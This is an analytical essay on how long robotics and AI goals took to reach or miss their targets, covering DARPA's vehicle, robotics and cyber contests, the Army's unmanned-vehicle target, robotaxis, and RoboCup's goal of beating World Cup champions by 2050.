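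Four of the five vehicles that finished the 2005 Grand Challenge met the ten-hour limit. DARPA stopped the fifth, a very large military lorry called TerraMax, at sunset. It spent the night in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day. The vehicle in twelfth place out of 23 travelled 26 miles, more than three times as far as the best entrant in 2004.

### What changed in 19 months

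According to DARPA's report, every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing, so the contest was largely "a software race". Stanford's winner, Stanley, was an ordinary diesel Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on the roof and six computers in the boot. It found its way like this:

1. Satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel speeds gave the car's position and tilt.
2. Five lasers on the roof measured the ground ahead.
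3. The software combined the laser readings into a map and marked each patch as drivable, blocked or unknown.
4. The camera picked out ground further away that looked like the nearby ground the lasers had found to be safe.
5. The software chose a path and a speed.

The fourth step dealt with a problem that DARPA's vehicle had not overcome in the 1980s, when engineers had to adjust its colour rules by hand whenever the light or the road changed. Stanley kept relearning what drivable ground looked like as it drove. If the road turned from grey gravel to red dirt, the lasers would confirm that the first few metres of dirt were flat, and the software would then treat red ground further ahead as drivable. This let Stanley see beyond the range of its lasers and so drive faster.

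Learning also made laser obstacle detection more reliable. On a bumpy track, a slight error in the estimate of the car's tilt can make flat ground look like a step. Stanford's team had a person drive the car and trained the software to treat everything under the wheels as safe. This cut the share of clear ground wrongly marked as obstacles from about one patch in eight to about one in 50,000.

The Stanford team formed only in July 2004, but it had a complete prototype of its vehicle, Stanley, driving in the desert by December. This left ten months for testing, during which Stanley covered many hundreds of miles by itself.

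DARPA credited the "competitive environment" for the progress. The prize did bring in new people, since 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005 had not entered the first race. But the larger field alone made a good entrant more likely, and the courses were different, so the distances of 7 miles and 132 miles are not directly comparable. The second race cost DARPA about $9.8 million, including the prize, which is less than the $13 million or more it had spent on its vehicle in the 1980s. However, the $9.8 million excludes the money and unpaid work that the teams and their sponsors contributed.

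DARPA argued in its report that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. That claim was fair for a closed route with no traffic. Each vehicle had a computer file of the route and its speed limits, so it did not have to decide where to go. DARPA acknowledged that building a vehicle able to work safely in every environment, including near soldiers and in cities, remained a challenge.

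### The Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA's third race tested part of that harder problem. In November 2007, 11 vehicles drove through a mock city on a disused air base at Victorville, California. They had to obey traffic laws, park, and handle junctions shared with other driverless vehicles and cars driven by people. Six completed the course, according to DARPA (2014), a retrospective published ten years after the first race. Carnegie Mellon's team won the $2 million first prize on points for speed and following California's driving rules.

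Team DAD reached only mile 26 of the 2005 desert race, but its vehicle carried a spinning unit with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. The team's founders sold an improved version through their company, Velodyne, and five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 Urban Challenge used it.

### Why the Army missed the 2015 target

The most direct cause was the end of the programme on which Congress had based the goal. According to *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*, a Congressional Research Service report (Feickert, 2014), Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a restructuring of the Future Combat System in April 2009 and cancelled its manned vehicles. The Army later cancelled the replacement programme too.

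Army officials blamed the shortfall on cost, difficulty and doubts about the vehicles' usefulness. Before the deadline, Heidi Shyu, who was in charge of Army purchasing, acknowledged that the Army would fall well short. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reported her view that the target had been "pretty aggressive" and proved too expensive and technically difficult. By then the Army was using small robots to deal with roadside bombs, but these were not the combat vehicles Congress had in mind.

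Supply lorries seemed a better prospect for automation than combat vehicles, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan were attacking convoys and DARPA had designed its 2005 route to resemble a supply run. The Army tested driverless lorries over tens of thousands of miles, but none reached the battlefield during those wars. Versprille's *Army still determining best Use for driverless vehicles* reports that the Army's budget for research and equipment had been falling twice as fast as its total budget since 2011. In the same article, Bryan McVeigh, a project manager, said the Army had not yet proved that "the juice is worth the squeeze".

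The technology was not ready either. The U.S. Army's *Army looks toward fully autonomous tactical vehicle* (April 2015) described full autonomy as something the service was still working towards. But remote control would have satisfied Congress, so the lack of full autonomy only partly explains why the target was missed. It also mattered that the Army had never settled what it wanted unmanned vehicles to do.

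### Ground robots in 2026

The Army's next attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a scout and escort that soldiers would control from a nearby armoured vehicle. In 2019 the Army planned light, medium and heavy versions. By 2024 it had reduced these to one, which it hoped to deliver to a first unit in the 2028 fiscal year. It stopped the programme in May 2025, partly to avoid paying one company almost $3 million for each vehicle. *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes an official on a 2024 test of off-road driving software: "industry is nowhere near where people think". *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that two months after the cancellation, a Senate committee still wanted the Army to buy six of the vehicles.

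American forces made some small-scale progress in 2026. The Marine Corps awarded a $20 million production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles, which *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) described as the first of its kind. In October the Army received orders to set up a command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). In December it was still planning an experiment in Minnesota to test supply robots for Arctic conditions (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

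Ukraine uses ground robots far more widely. They had carried out more than 100,000 missions at the front by 20 August 2026, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). But in one Ukrainian brigade with a battalion of such robots, about 95 per cent of missions delivered supplies or evacuated casualties, and only 2 per cent involved combat. Human operators control most of the robots by radio, satellite link or fibre-optic cable.

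Cheap remote-controlled robots suit these jobs because an army can afford to lose them. When a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. Losing six Robotic Combat Vehicles, at $3 million each, would have cost $18 million. Many American ground robots remain more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys, according to *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026).

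Attacks are harder for robots than deliveries. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine attacked with the robots alone in the autumn of 2026, and that Russian drones defeated them. Ukraine's experience shows that an army can use unmanned ground vehicles in large numbers without solving autonomous driving, but not that robots could replace a third of an army's tanks and troop carriers.

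### Scoring the 2015 target

The original wording set the goal as a third of a family of combat vehicles that the Army never fielded, so the share cannot be calculated. The Army would have met the goal if it had bought a few of the programme's armed robots and none of its manned vehicles, because every vehicle counted would have been unmanned.

| | Original wording | Common reading |
|---|---|---|
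| Vehicles counted | Those bought through the Future Combat System | All American ground combat vehicles |
| Test | One third unmanned, with remote control allowed | The same |
| Result in 2015 | No such fleet | Missed |
| Result by December 2026 | No such fleet | Not met |
| Delay ratio | Cannot be calculated | More than 1.7 |

The lower limit comes from (2026 − 2000) ÷ (2015 − 2000) = 26 ÷ 15 = 1.7. It is almost certainly far too low, because unmanned vehicles made up a negligible share of the American combat fleet in 2026. Armies also replace armoured vehicles slowly. In September 2026 the US Army had only just received competing prototypes of a replacement for the Bradley, which entered service in the early 1980s (Trevithick 2026, *Competing Bradley Fighting Vehicle Replacement Prototypes Delivered To The U.S. Army*). Even if a robot had been ready in 2010, the Army would have had trouble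 making it a third of the fleet in five years.

Although the original wording should normally take priority, the common reading is better here because Congress wanted unmanned vehicles in service, and cancelling the programme did not provide any. The goal for aircraft also failed. In 2010 the deep-strike fleet contained only manned B-2 bombers, because the F-117s had retired and the Pentagon had ended its main programme for unmanned combat aircraft in 2006.

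### How robotaxis compare

The races had more effect on civilian transport than on combat vehicles. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. If that launch counts as fulfilling Brin's prediction, the delay ratio is (2020 − 2012) ÷ (2017 − 2012) = 1.6. By 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

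It took 13 years to get from the Urban Challenge to a public robotaxi service, even with billions of dollars of investment. The 2007 race lasted only a few hours, which was too short to reveal the rare failures that a taxi company has to prevent. A serious accident could also end a business. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise suspended its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

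Robotaxis arrived before unmanned combat vehicles because their makers could choose an easier setting. Waymo maps its streets in detail, picks its cities and can send staff to help a car that gets stuck. A combat vehicle has to cross unmapped ground, keep up with skilled human crews, and work while an enemy tries to jam its communications. Fifteen years after the first race, Army Technology observed that armed forces had been slow to adopt self-driving vehicles, although DARPA had held the races for military purposes. The article also wrongly cited Tesla's Autopilot as an example of fully autonomous driving, since Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road.

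The comparison is too favorable to robotaxis, however, because Brin's prediction required only a service that some people could use, while Congress wanted a third of a fleet to be unmanned. Robotaxis made up far less than a third of American taxis when Waymo's service opened.

### The Robotics Challenge of 2015

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident prompted DARPA's next large contest. Radiation had kept workers out of parts of the plant where quick action might have limited the damage, so DARPA asked for robots that could enter buildings and use tools made for people. After a trial event in December 2013 went well, DARPA made the final harder.

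In June 2015, 23 robots competed at a fairground in Pomona, California. Each had an hour to complete eight tasks, with one point for each:

1. drive a small vehicle to the site
2. get out of it
3. open a door and go through
4. turn a valve
5. cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
6. do a surprise task, such as pulling a lever
7. cross rubble or uneven ground
8. climb some stairs

These robots were less autonomous than Stanley because people operated them remotely. DARPA deliberately made the connection unreliable once a robot was indoors, so the robots had to do some of the work themselves. Operators typically told a robot what to do, and the software worked out how to move its limbs.

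Three teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean university KAIST finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won the $2 million first prize. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida took a little over 50 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon took about 55. A healthy adult could probably finish the course in less than ten minutes.

Many robots fell, some while getting out of the vehicle and others at the door or on the rubble. Videos of the falls spread widely. Only Carnegie Mellon's robot got up again without help. KAIST's winning robot avoided walking wherever it could by kneeling and rolling on wheels attached to its knees and feet. This was a sensible strategy, but it meant that the best score was little evidence of progress in walking.

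None of the robots went on to routine disaster work, and their main influence was on later research and products. Several teams had used Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid. The company retired that hydraulic model in 2024 in favour of an electric one aimed at factory work. DARPA held the final about six months after its original date of December 2014, but it never set a date for deploying robots in disasters.

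### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 DARPA announced a two-year contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software. Organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and each team's system had to work without human help. The system could demonstrate each flaw with an input that made the program fail, and then write a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program.

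For example, a program might set aside space for 100 characters of a user's name but not check the length. A system would enter a 101-character name, see the program crash, and add a line that rejects names over 100 characters. In practice the flaws were much harder to find, and the final covered about 54 million lines of code.

DARPA paid seven finalists $2 million each after a semi-final in August 2024, in which the entrants together found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, about four-fifths of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize.

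The increase between the two events is impressive, although the finalists had larger budgets and worked on different programs. The totals also combine all seven systems' results, so they are better than any single team's score.

The systems cost an average of about $152 per task to run. Each task was a piece of software to examine, which might contain several flaws or none, so this figure is not directly comparable to the thousands of dollars that companies often pay an outside researcher who reports a serious flaw. It also excludes the cost of the teams' two years of development and the $22.5 million or more that DARPA paid to the finalists and winners.

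DARPA planned more carefully for how the systems would be used after this contest than it had for the Robotics Challenge. It required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and set aside another $1.4 million to integrate them into real projects. Software is also easier to deploy than a robot because a company can copy it and run it on ordinary computers.

### Why a contest date is not a forecast

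DARPA held these contests roughly when it had planned to, apart from a six-month delay to the Robotics Challenge final. This does not show that it forecasts well, because a contest date is only when entrants will be tested. DARPA did not promise that a vehicle would cross the desert in March 2004. Scoring the race as a goal set in 2003 for 2004 and met in 2005 would give a delay ratio of 2, but it would treat the offer of a prize as a prediction that someone would win it.

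A contest's rules determine whether winning it shows that the problem has been solved. In a ranked contest the best entrant wins, however badly everyone does, while a contest with a fixed threshold can end without a winner. If DARPA had ranked the entrants in its 2004 challenge, Carnegie Mellon would have won $1 million for travelling seven miles, and news reports might have announced the winner of a driverless race across the Mojave.

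| Contest | Finalists | Rule for the main prize | Finalists that did the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 15 | Fastest to finish within 10 hours | 0 |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 23 | Fastest to finish within 10 hours | 4, plus 1 over the time limit |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 11 | Best on time and traffic rules | 6 |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | 23 | Most tasks, then shortest time | 3 |
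| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | 7 | Most points for flaws and patches | 0 |

The Robotics Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge would both have had winners no matter how few tasks the best robot completed or how few flaws the best program found, so their scores are more informative than their prizes. KAIST's robot scored eight points out of eight, which means it completed every task, but Team Atlanta could have won first place without its system finding most of the flaws.

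A threshold is also an imperfect measure, because the organisers choose it. DARPA set the speed limits in the 2005 race so that a vehicle could finish in about six hours, four hours under the time limit, and it could have picked a time limit that every vehicle or no vehicle met. Before the Robotics Challenge final, it saw the entrants' abilities in trials and adjusted the difficulty. The number of finishers therefore partly depends on how well DARPA judged the entrants' abilities.

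A threshold prize also gives the sponsor little reason to predict accurately. If nobody wins, the sponsor keeps the prize money, as DARPA did in 2004, so it can reasonably offer a prize for a goal that it thinks entrants will probably miss. Running the event still costs money, but a failed race can attract better entrants to the next one.

Repeated contests with the same threshold would give better evidence about timing. The two desert races came close, and they place the first success between March 2004 and October 2005. But DARPA moved on to a different problem after each success. It never ran the desert race every year to see how soon most vehicles could finish or how many miles they could drive between failures. Those results would have been more useful for estimating when the vehicles could enter service.

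## RoboCup and the goal of beating the World Cup champions by 2050

DARPA set a new task after each success, but RoboCup, an international robot competition, has kept the same final goal since 1997. The goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winners at football by the middle of the century, under official FIFA rules. Most people involved shorten the date to 2050. *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) quotes the full statement in its history of the Humanoid League, RoboCup's competition for human-shaped robots.

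The first RoboCup took place in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. According to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), the founders no longer thought chess was enough of a challenge and wanted one that combined AI with a physical body. By the end of 2026, 29 of the 53 years between the first RoboCup and the 2050 deadline had passed, so the delay ratio is at least 29 ÷ 53, or about 0.5.

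### What would count as winning

Although a football match has a clear result, a robot team could win one without impressing anyone, because FIFA wrote its rules for people and they do not limit a player's size or shape. *The human in the loop* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann et al., 2024), a review by RoboCup researchers, describes an imaginary robot as large as the goal that never lets in a shot, and another that fires the ball from a cannon.

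The review builds on limits that Peter Stone and two colleagues proposed in 2010. They said that robots should not be much faster, stronger or more precise than people, and that teammates should differ somewhat in ability and communicate only through sounds people can hear. The Humanoid League already requires two legs, two arms and a head, and bans laser scanners because people have no equivalent sense.

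Nobody has agreed the rules for the final match, and whoever writes them will partly decide how hard it is for the robots to win. A strict speed limit would make winning harder, while letting the robots share everything they see by radio would make it easier. The goal also doesn't specify the men's or the women's World Cup. It requires only one win, but a series would be better evidence because the weaker side sometimes wins a football match. The champions would also have to agree to play.

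### What the founders meant by the date

Burkhard, Asada and colleagues (2004), in *RoboCup*, reported on an October 2003 meeting of RoboCup's executive committee. In the introduction, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wrote that the founders had stated the 2050 goal "not as an exact scientific goal, but as an audacious challenge to pursue". They had chosen a distant target because they knew the research would take a long time.

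In a questionnaire before the meeting, the committee's members forecast when parts of the problem would be solved. They expected robots to see well enough to play outdoors in changing light within 10 to 20 years, and to learn to play against unfamiliar opponents in about the same time. They thought it would take 15, 20 or 30 years to build robust hardware that could move on outdoor ground and handle a ball as people do. The longest estimate ran to 2033, which seemed to leave 17 years to spare before 2050.

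A deadline as distant as 2050 puts little pressure on anyone. According to Gerndt and colleagues, RoboCup's trustees complained in 2013 that the leagues were making small improvements instead of working toward the 2050 goal. The Humanoid League responded by allowing taller robots in KidSize, its smallest class, and more than doubling the area of that class's field.

### The 2014 roadmap and what teams played

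At the league's first competition, in 2002, about a dozen university teams had their robots balance on one leg and take penalty kicks. Many of the robots needed a cable or a remote control. Two-a-side matches became the main KidSize event in 2005, and teams had four players by 2014.

In 2014 the RoboCup Humanoid League's technical committee set out the remaining steps in its *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap*. Every five years the robots would get taller and the field and matches longer, until in 2040 the robots would play only against people, under full FIFA rules. The table compares the plan with the draft rules for 2020 and with what teams played in 2025 and 2026.

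| Year | | Minimum robot height | Field length | Players per team | Minutes per half | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Plan | 40 cm | 10 m | 4 | 10 | Robots |
| 2020 | Plan | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 | Robots |
| 2020 | Draft rules | 40 cm | 9 or 14 m | 2 to 4 | 10 | Robots |
| 2025 | Plan | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 | Robots |
| 2025 | Played | KidSize class kept | 9 or 14 m | 3 in the tallest class | 10 | Robots, and people once |
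| 2026 | Played | None | 9 to 14 m, and 22 m once | 3 to 7, and 11 once | 10 | Robots |
| 2030 | Plan | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 | Amateurs |
| 2035 | Plan | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 | Junior champions |
| 2040 | Plan | 140 cm | 90 to 120 m | 11 | 45 | People only |

The row for the 2020 rules comes from the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Laws of the Game 2019/2020* (2019). The rules had three classes. The tallest robots played two a side on the 14-metre field, and the smallest played four a side on the 9-metre one. Nobody played under these rules in 2020, because the pandemic stopped RoboCup from meeting in person in 2020 or 2021. The pandemic explains some of the delay but not most of it, since the rules for 2020 were already far behind the plan.

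By 2025 the tallest robots were playing three a side on a field less than half as long as planned. The league had also scheduled running contests for 2020 and jumping and heading contests for 2025. In 2022 its technical committee acknowledged that its robots could not run.

The roadmap scheduled the first competitive games against amateurs for 2030, with the technical committee as a possible opponent. People played the winning humanoid team five years earlier, in 2025, according to Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), an interview with the trustee Alessandra Rossi, who took part in the game. The people won, but Rossi found the robots surprisingly fast. RoboCup's trustees had already been playing a team of wheeled robots every year. Those robots scored their first goal against the trustees in 2014 but had still not won by 2024.

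### Why the league dropped its schedule

In 2019, the technical committee proposed replacing the 2014 roadmap. It revised the draft in the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2020 to 2050* (2020) and *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022). Critics had objected that research advances through breakthroughs, not in equal steps every five years. Some planned changes had also proved unrealistic. The 2014 roadmap would have abolished the KidSize class in 2020, but in 2019 KidSize attracted more applications than the two larger classes together.

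The new drafts contain no dates for the larger fields. The field grows when at least three teams have robots that can cross the current one in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. Teams and local organisers then get two years' notice. For the tallest robots, the steps are:

| Current field | Speed needed | Kick needed | Next field | Players on the next field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 9 m | 0.7 m/s | 7 m | 21 × 14 m | 3 |
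| 21 × 14 m | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m | 32 × 21 m | 4 |
| 32 × 21 m | 1.6 m/s | 16 m | 43 × 32 m | 6 |
| 43 × 32 m | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m | 65 × 43 m | 8 |
| 65 × 43 m | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m | 105 × 70 m | 11 |

Speed is the furthest distance a robot travels in five seconds, divided by five. Matches would also get longer once robots could play, on average, for half the length of a half without human help. For example, halves would go from ten minutes to fifteen once robots averaged five minutes without help.

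This is a sensible way to run a competition, because robots that are too slow for a field spend most of the match walking to the ball, and few teams have the space to practise on a full pitch or the money for eleven robots. But these thresholds only determine when a field is worth using. The last one, 3.25 metres per second, is a jogging pace of under 12 km/h, so robots could qualify for a full-sized pitch and still have no chance against professionals.

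The new drafts also make it harder to judge whether RoboCup is on course for 2050, because they set no deadlines for individual steps. The 2014 roadmap was badly wrong, but its dates made it clear by 2020 that the league was behind, just as DARPA's yearly milestones had shown which parts of its vehicle project were late. In 2022 the pitch for the tallest robots still needed five enlargements to reach full size. With two years' notice for each, these would take at least ten years, and at one every five years they would take until 2047.

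### What RoboCup's members expect

*Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers, 2023) reports a survey that asked RoboCup members when a full match between humanoid robots and people would first take place, and what the score would be in 2050. The survey was sent to RoboCup's mailing lists and received 39 answers from students, professors and people in industry, who had been involved in RoboCup for an average of nine and a half years.

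The median answer for the first full match was 2040. Most answers fell between 2025 and 2100, though one person wrote 9999, presumably meaning never. The answers about the 2050 match were:

| Expected result in 2050 | Respondents | Share | Median winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People win | 27 | 69% | 5 goals |
| Robots win | 8 | 21% | 2.5 goals |
| Draw | 4 | 10% | None |

Fourteen of the 39 thought the robots would not score at all.

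The 21 per cent is a share of respondents, not a probability. If all 39 had given the robots a 40 per cent chance, they could all still have predicted a human win. The survey had no question about when the robots would first win, so it gives no estimate of how late the goal will be. Most respondents did, however, expect a delay ratio above 1.

The survey is good evidence that RoboCup's members don't expect to meet their goal by 2050, though they can reasonably work towards a goal they expect to miss. Allen Newell's group published its doubts about ARPA's speech goal together with the goal, whereas outsiders had to wait about 25 years for a survey to learn of the doubts within RoboCup.

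Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues' sample was small, and the respondents chose whether to answer. They may have been more optimistic than other roboticists because they had given years to RoboCup, or less optimistic because they had often seen robots fall. Their median answer, 2040, is also the year given in the 2014 roadmap for full matches against people, and some respondents may have repeated it. They also answered before most teams could buy a robot that walked well. They ranked locomotion as both the most important and the most difficult of twelve research areas, and it improved quickly soon after the survey.

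### The first match with eleven robots on each side

On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two teams of eleven humanoid robots played football against each other for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. Both teams used robots made by the Beijing company Booster Robotics.

*B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the winning team, describes the match as a demo, separate from the championship. The field measured 22 by 14 metres, the largest size in the rules. In January, the organisers still thought a field of that size was unlikely at the event, according to the Humanoid Soccer League's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026).

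Each B-Human robot made its own decisions, using its own camera and short radio messages from its teammates:

1. A neural network found the ball and the other robots in the camera picture 60 times a second.
2. The robot worked out its own position from the lines on the field, typically to within about 10 cm.
3. The robots voted on a tactic, such as how many should defend, and the majority won.
4. Each robot calculated which teammate should take which position. The one that could reach the ball soonest went for it.
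5. The robot with the ball compared a shot with a pass to each teammate. If a pass had an 80 per cent chance of arriving and the receiver a 50 per cent chance of scoring, the pass was worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The robot would prefer it to a shot with a 30 per cent chance.

The fourth step became much harder with full teams. Ten outfield players can fill ten positions in about 3.6 million ways. B-Human's old software checked every one, which took 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but the robots needed an answer every 17 milliseconds. The team switched to a method that finds the same answer about 7,000 times faster.

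The match showed that eleven robots could play together without human control, but it was a single game between two teams using the same make of robot. It also showed little about how good the robots were, because B-Human dominated its class that year and had beaten HTWK Robots 8–1 and 6–0 in matches with fewer players at the same event. B-Human played another eleven-a-side demonstration later in 2026, against HTWhIRLK.

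### Whether the robots were "full-sized"

The RoboCup Federation announced that "two full-sized humanoid robot teams" had never played each other before. This is true if "full-sized" refers to the number of players, but not if it refers to the robots, since robots up to 180 cm tall had played two a side in 2019 (Paetzel and Hofer, 2019, *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050*).

B-Human's Booster K1 robots are about 95 cm tall, roughly the height of a three-year-old child. They belong to a class for robots under 125 cm and 25 kg, while the class for the largest robots allows up to 190 cm and 80 kg, according to RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026).

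The Federation also called it a "full-sized soccer game" on "a real field", but the field was 308 square metres, about 4 per cent of the area of a 105 by 70 metre pitch. The players' height does not explain the difference, because a pitch scaled to players about half as tall as adults would be about 55 metres long, two and a half times the length of the one in Incheon.

The match changes the score of the 2014 roadmap, but only for some of its targets:

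| Target in the 2014 roadmap | Planned for | Reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players per team | 2020 | 2026 | 2.0 |
| Field 20 m long | 2020 | 2026 | 2.0 |
| Halves of 20 minutes | 2020 | Not by the end of 2026 | More than 2.0 |
| Field 30 m long | 2025 | Not by the end of 2026 | More than 1.1 |
| Match against amateurs | 2030 | 2025, if a defeat counts | 0.7 |
| Eleven players per team | 2040 | 2026, as a demonstration | 0.5 |

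The robots were ahead of schedule on the number of players, which depends largely on money and software, but behind on field size and match length, which depend more on the robots' bodies.

### What bought robots and learned movements changed

For most of the league's history, teams built their own robots, and at the first competition the organisers took 20 per cent off the scores of teams that had bought theirs. The Korean company Robotis released a small humanoid in 2011, and by 2014 half the teams applying for KidSize used it or based their robot on it. In 2026, 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used Booster's robots, and teams using them won all three classes, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026).

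Buying the robots saved B-Human a lot of time. The team had used much smaller robots before and had less than six months to work with the new ones. It kept much of its existing software, including the parts that track the ball and players, and replaced the parts that recognise the ball and control the legs.

Most teams had previously programmed walking by planning each step to keep the robot balanced over its feet. This works on flat ground, but it requires a lot of adjustment by hand, and robots could not run or jump this way. According to B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026), the team replaced all of its robots' movements that year with ones produced by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many movements, usually in a simulation, and gradually learns to control the motors in ways that earn high scores, for example by walking at the right speed without falling.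 B-Human's robots learned to walk, kick with different strengths and stand up after a fall.

The new robots walked at up to 2 metres per second. This would be fast enough for the 43-metre field in the 2022 draft, but three teams would have to walk that fast and also kick the ball 16 metres.

Better motors and commercial robots came largely from outside RoboCup, so its members would have found it hard to foresee them by extrapolating from their own results. This supports the technical committee's argument that progress comes in jumps and makes the survey's pessimistic results less reliable. But a jump in walking doesn't show that the next problem will be solved as quickly. Dreyfus made the same point in 1965 about early successes in AI.

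Four of the largest remaining gaps are at least partly physical, so The Next Web went too far in concluding that "The hard problem is no longer the body. It is the brain."

### Running

In 2024 Rossi and colleagues reported that the fastest known running humanoid with electric motors, Honda's ASIMO, had a top speed of 9 km/h. Usain Bolt's top speed was 44.72 km/h, about five times as fast. This comparison is now out of date, as The Next Web reported in July 2026 that humanoid robots had beaten a human half-marathon record. It did not specify which record, but a robot that beat either the men's world record of about 57 minutes or the women's of about 63 must have averaged at least 20 km/h.

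One of the 2014 roadmap's challenges for 2040 was to outrun an Olympic champion. If robots have beaten the men's record, they arguably met this challenge over long distances in 2026, after 12 of the 26 years, which gives a delay ratio of about 0.5.

Professional footballers sprint at more than 30 km/h, stop suddenly and change direction while controlling a ball. B-Human's robots moved at up to 7 km/h and turned at up to 120 degrees a second, so turning around took them at least a second and a half. The half-marathon showed that two-legged robots can run fast, which was in doubt a few years ago, but no robot had yet combined that speed with football skills.

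### Balls in the air

B-Human's robots could not track a ball through the air, and the team made fixing this its first priority for future work. Most robots in the league estimate a ball's distance by assuming it is on the ground. If a robot's camera is 90 cm up and the ball is 3 metres away and 45 cm off the ground, the ball appears in the same direction as one on the ground 6 metres away, so the robot estimates twice the true distance.

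Two cameras can measure the distance to the ball at short range by comparing its position in each picture, as human eyes do. The cameras on a robot's head are so close together that the difference becomes too small to measure when the ball is far away. On a full pitch, the ball may be more than 100 metres away. In 2019, the best system among the tallest robots could reliably detect it at up to 10 metres.

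After seeing the ball, a robot still has to jump, head it or control it before it bounces. The roadmap had set 2025 as the date for heading. Robots without these skills would probably lose however well they passed, because professional teams could simply keep the ball in the air.

### Contact with human players

Rossi and colleagues calculated the force of a collision with one of RoboCup's wheeled robots. A 40 kg robot moving at 4 metres per second that stops in a hundredth of a second exerts an average force of:

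40 × 4 ÷ 0.01 = 16,000 newtons

A force of 16,000 newtons is roughly the weight of a small car. A soft cover that stretched the collision to a twentieth of a second would reduce the force to 3,200 newtons. The problem gets worse as robots approach human ability, because an 80 kg robot running at 8 metres per second has four times as much momentum and would exert 64,000 newtons in a collision lasting a hundredth of a second.

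Human footballers are about as heavy and fast as the robots would be, but their bodies are softer and they try to protect themselves and one another. Robots can also fall on people, who would need to trust them before agreeing to play. The safest robots would be slow, light and ready to avoid contact, but they would also be easy to beat. Rossi and colleagues thought this conflict might be impossible to resolve.

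The league has made some progress with falls. People used to walk behind the tallest robots to catch them, but by 2025 the robots no longer had a handler each. According to the Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2*, the organisers plan to reduce the league to two classes, one for robots that can play with children aged up to ten and one for robots that can play with teenagers and adults. Matches with people would test contact safety long before 2050, but the organisers have set no date for them.

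### Stamina

RoboCup matches in 2015 lasted 20 minutes, compared with 90 for a professional football match, because the robots' batteries ran down quickly and their motors were weak for their weight. In 2026, matches still typically lasted 20 minutes, although those at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing lasted 30.

A half-marathon at record pace takes about an hour. If the robots finished without changing batteries, this suggests that batteries need not remain the main obstacle. But steady running uses energy more evenly than football, and a robot that could sprint, jump and kick like a professional would probably need much more power. It would also have to survive 90 minutes of falls and collisions. Substitutes could help, but FIFA's rules allow only a few.

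### How many attempts remain

In 2015 Gerndt and colleagues estimated that each generation of robots took three to five years to develop, which left seven to twelve generations before 2050. At that pace, only about five to eight would remain after 2026. But Rossi thought in 2026 that the best robot available might be outdated within a year or two. At that rate, teams could have twelve or more generations left.

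This is the main reason to give the robots a better chance than the survey's respondents did. The main reason for caution is that the robots must reach a professional standard in every important skill at once, and in 2026 they had not yet mastered sprinting, heading or safe tackling.

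## The University of Tokyo entrance exam and the mathematics olympiad

Two AI goals of the 2010s used human exams as their tests. These exams already had questions, a marking scheme and a pass mark, whereas RoboCup's organisers have yet to write the rules for their final match. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) set out to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam by 2021. In 2019 a group of researchers challenged their field to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, without setting a deadline.

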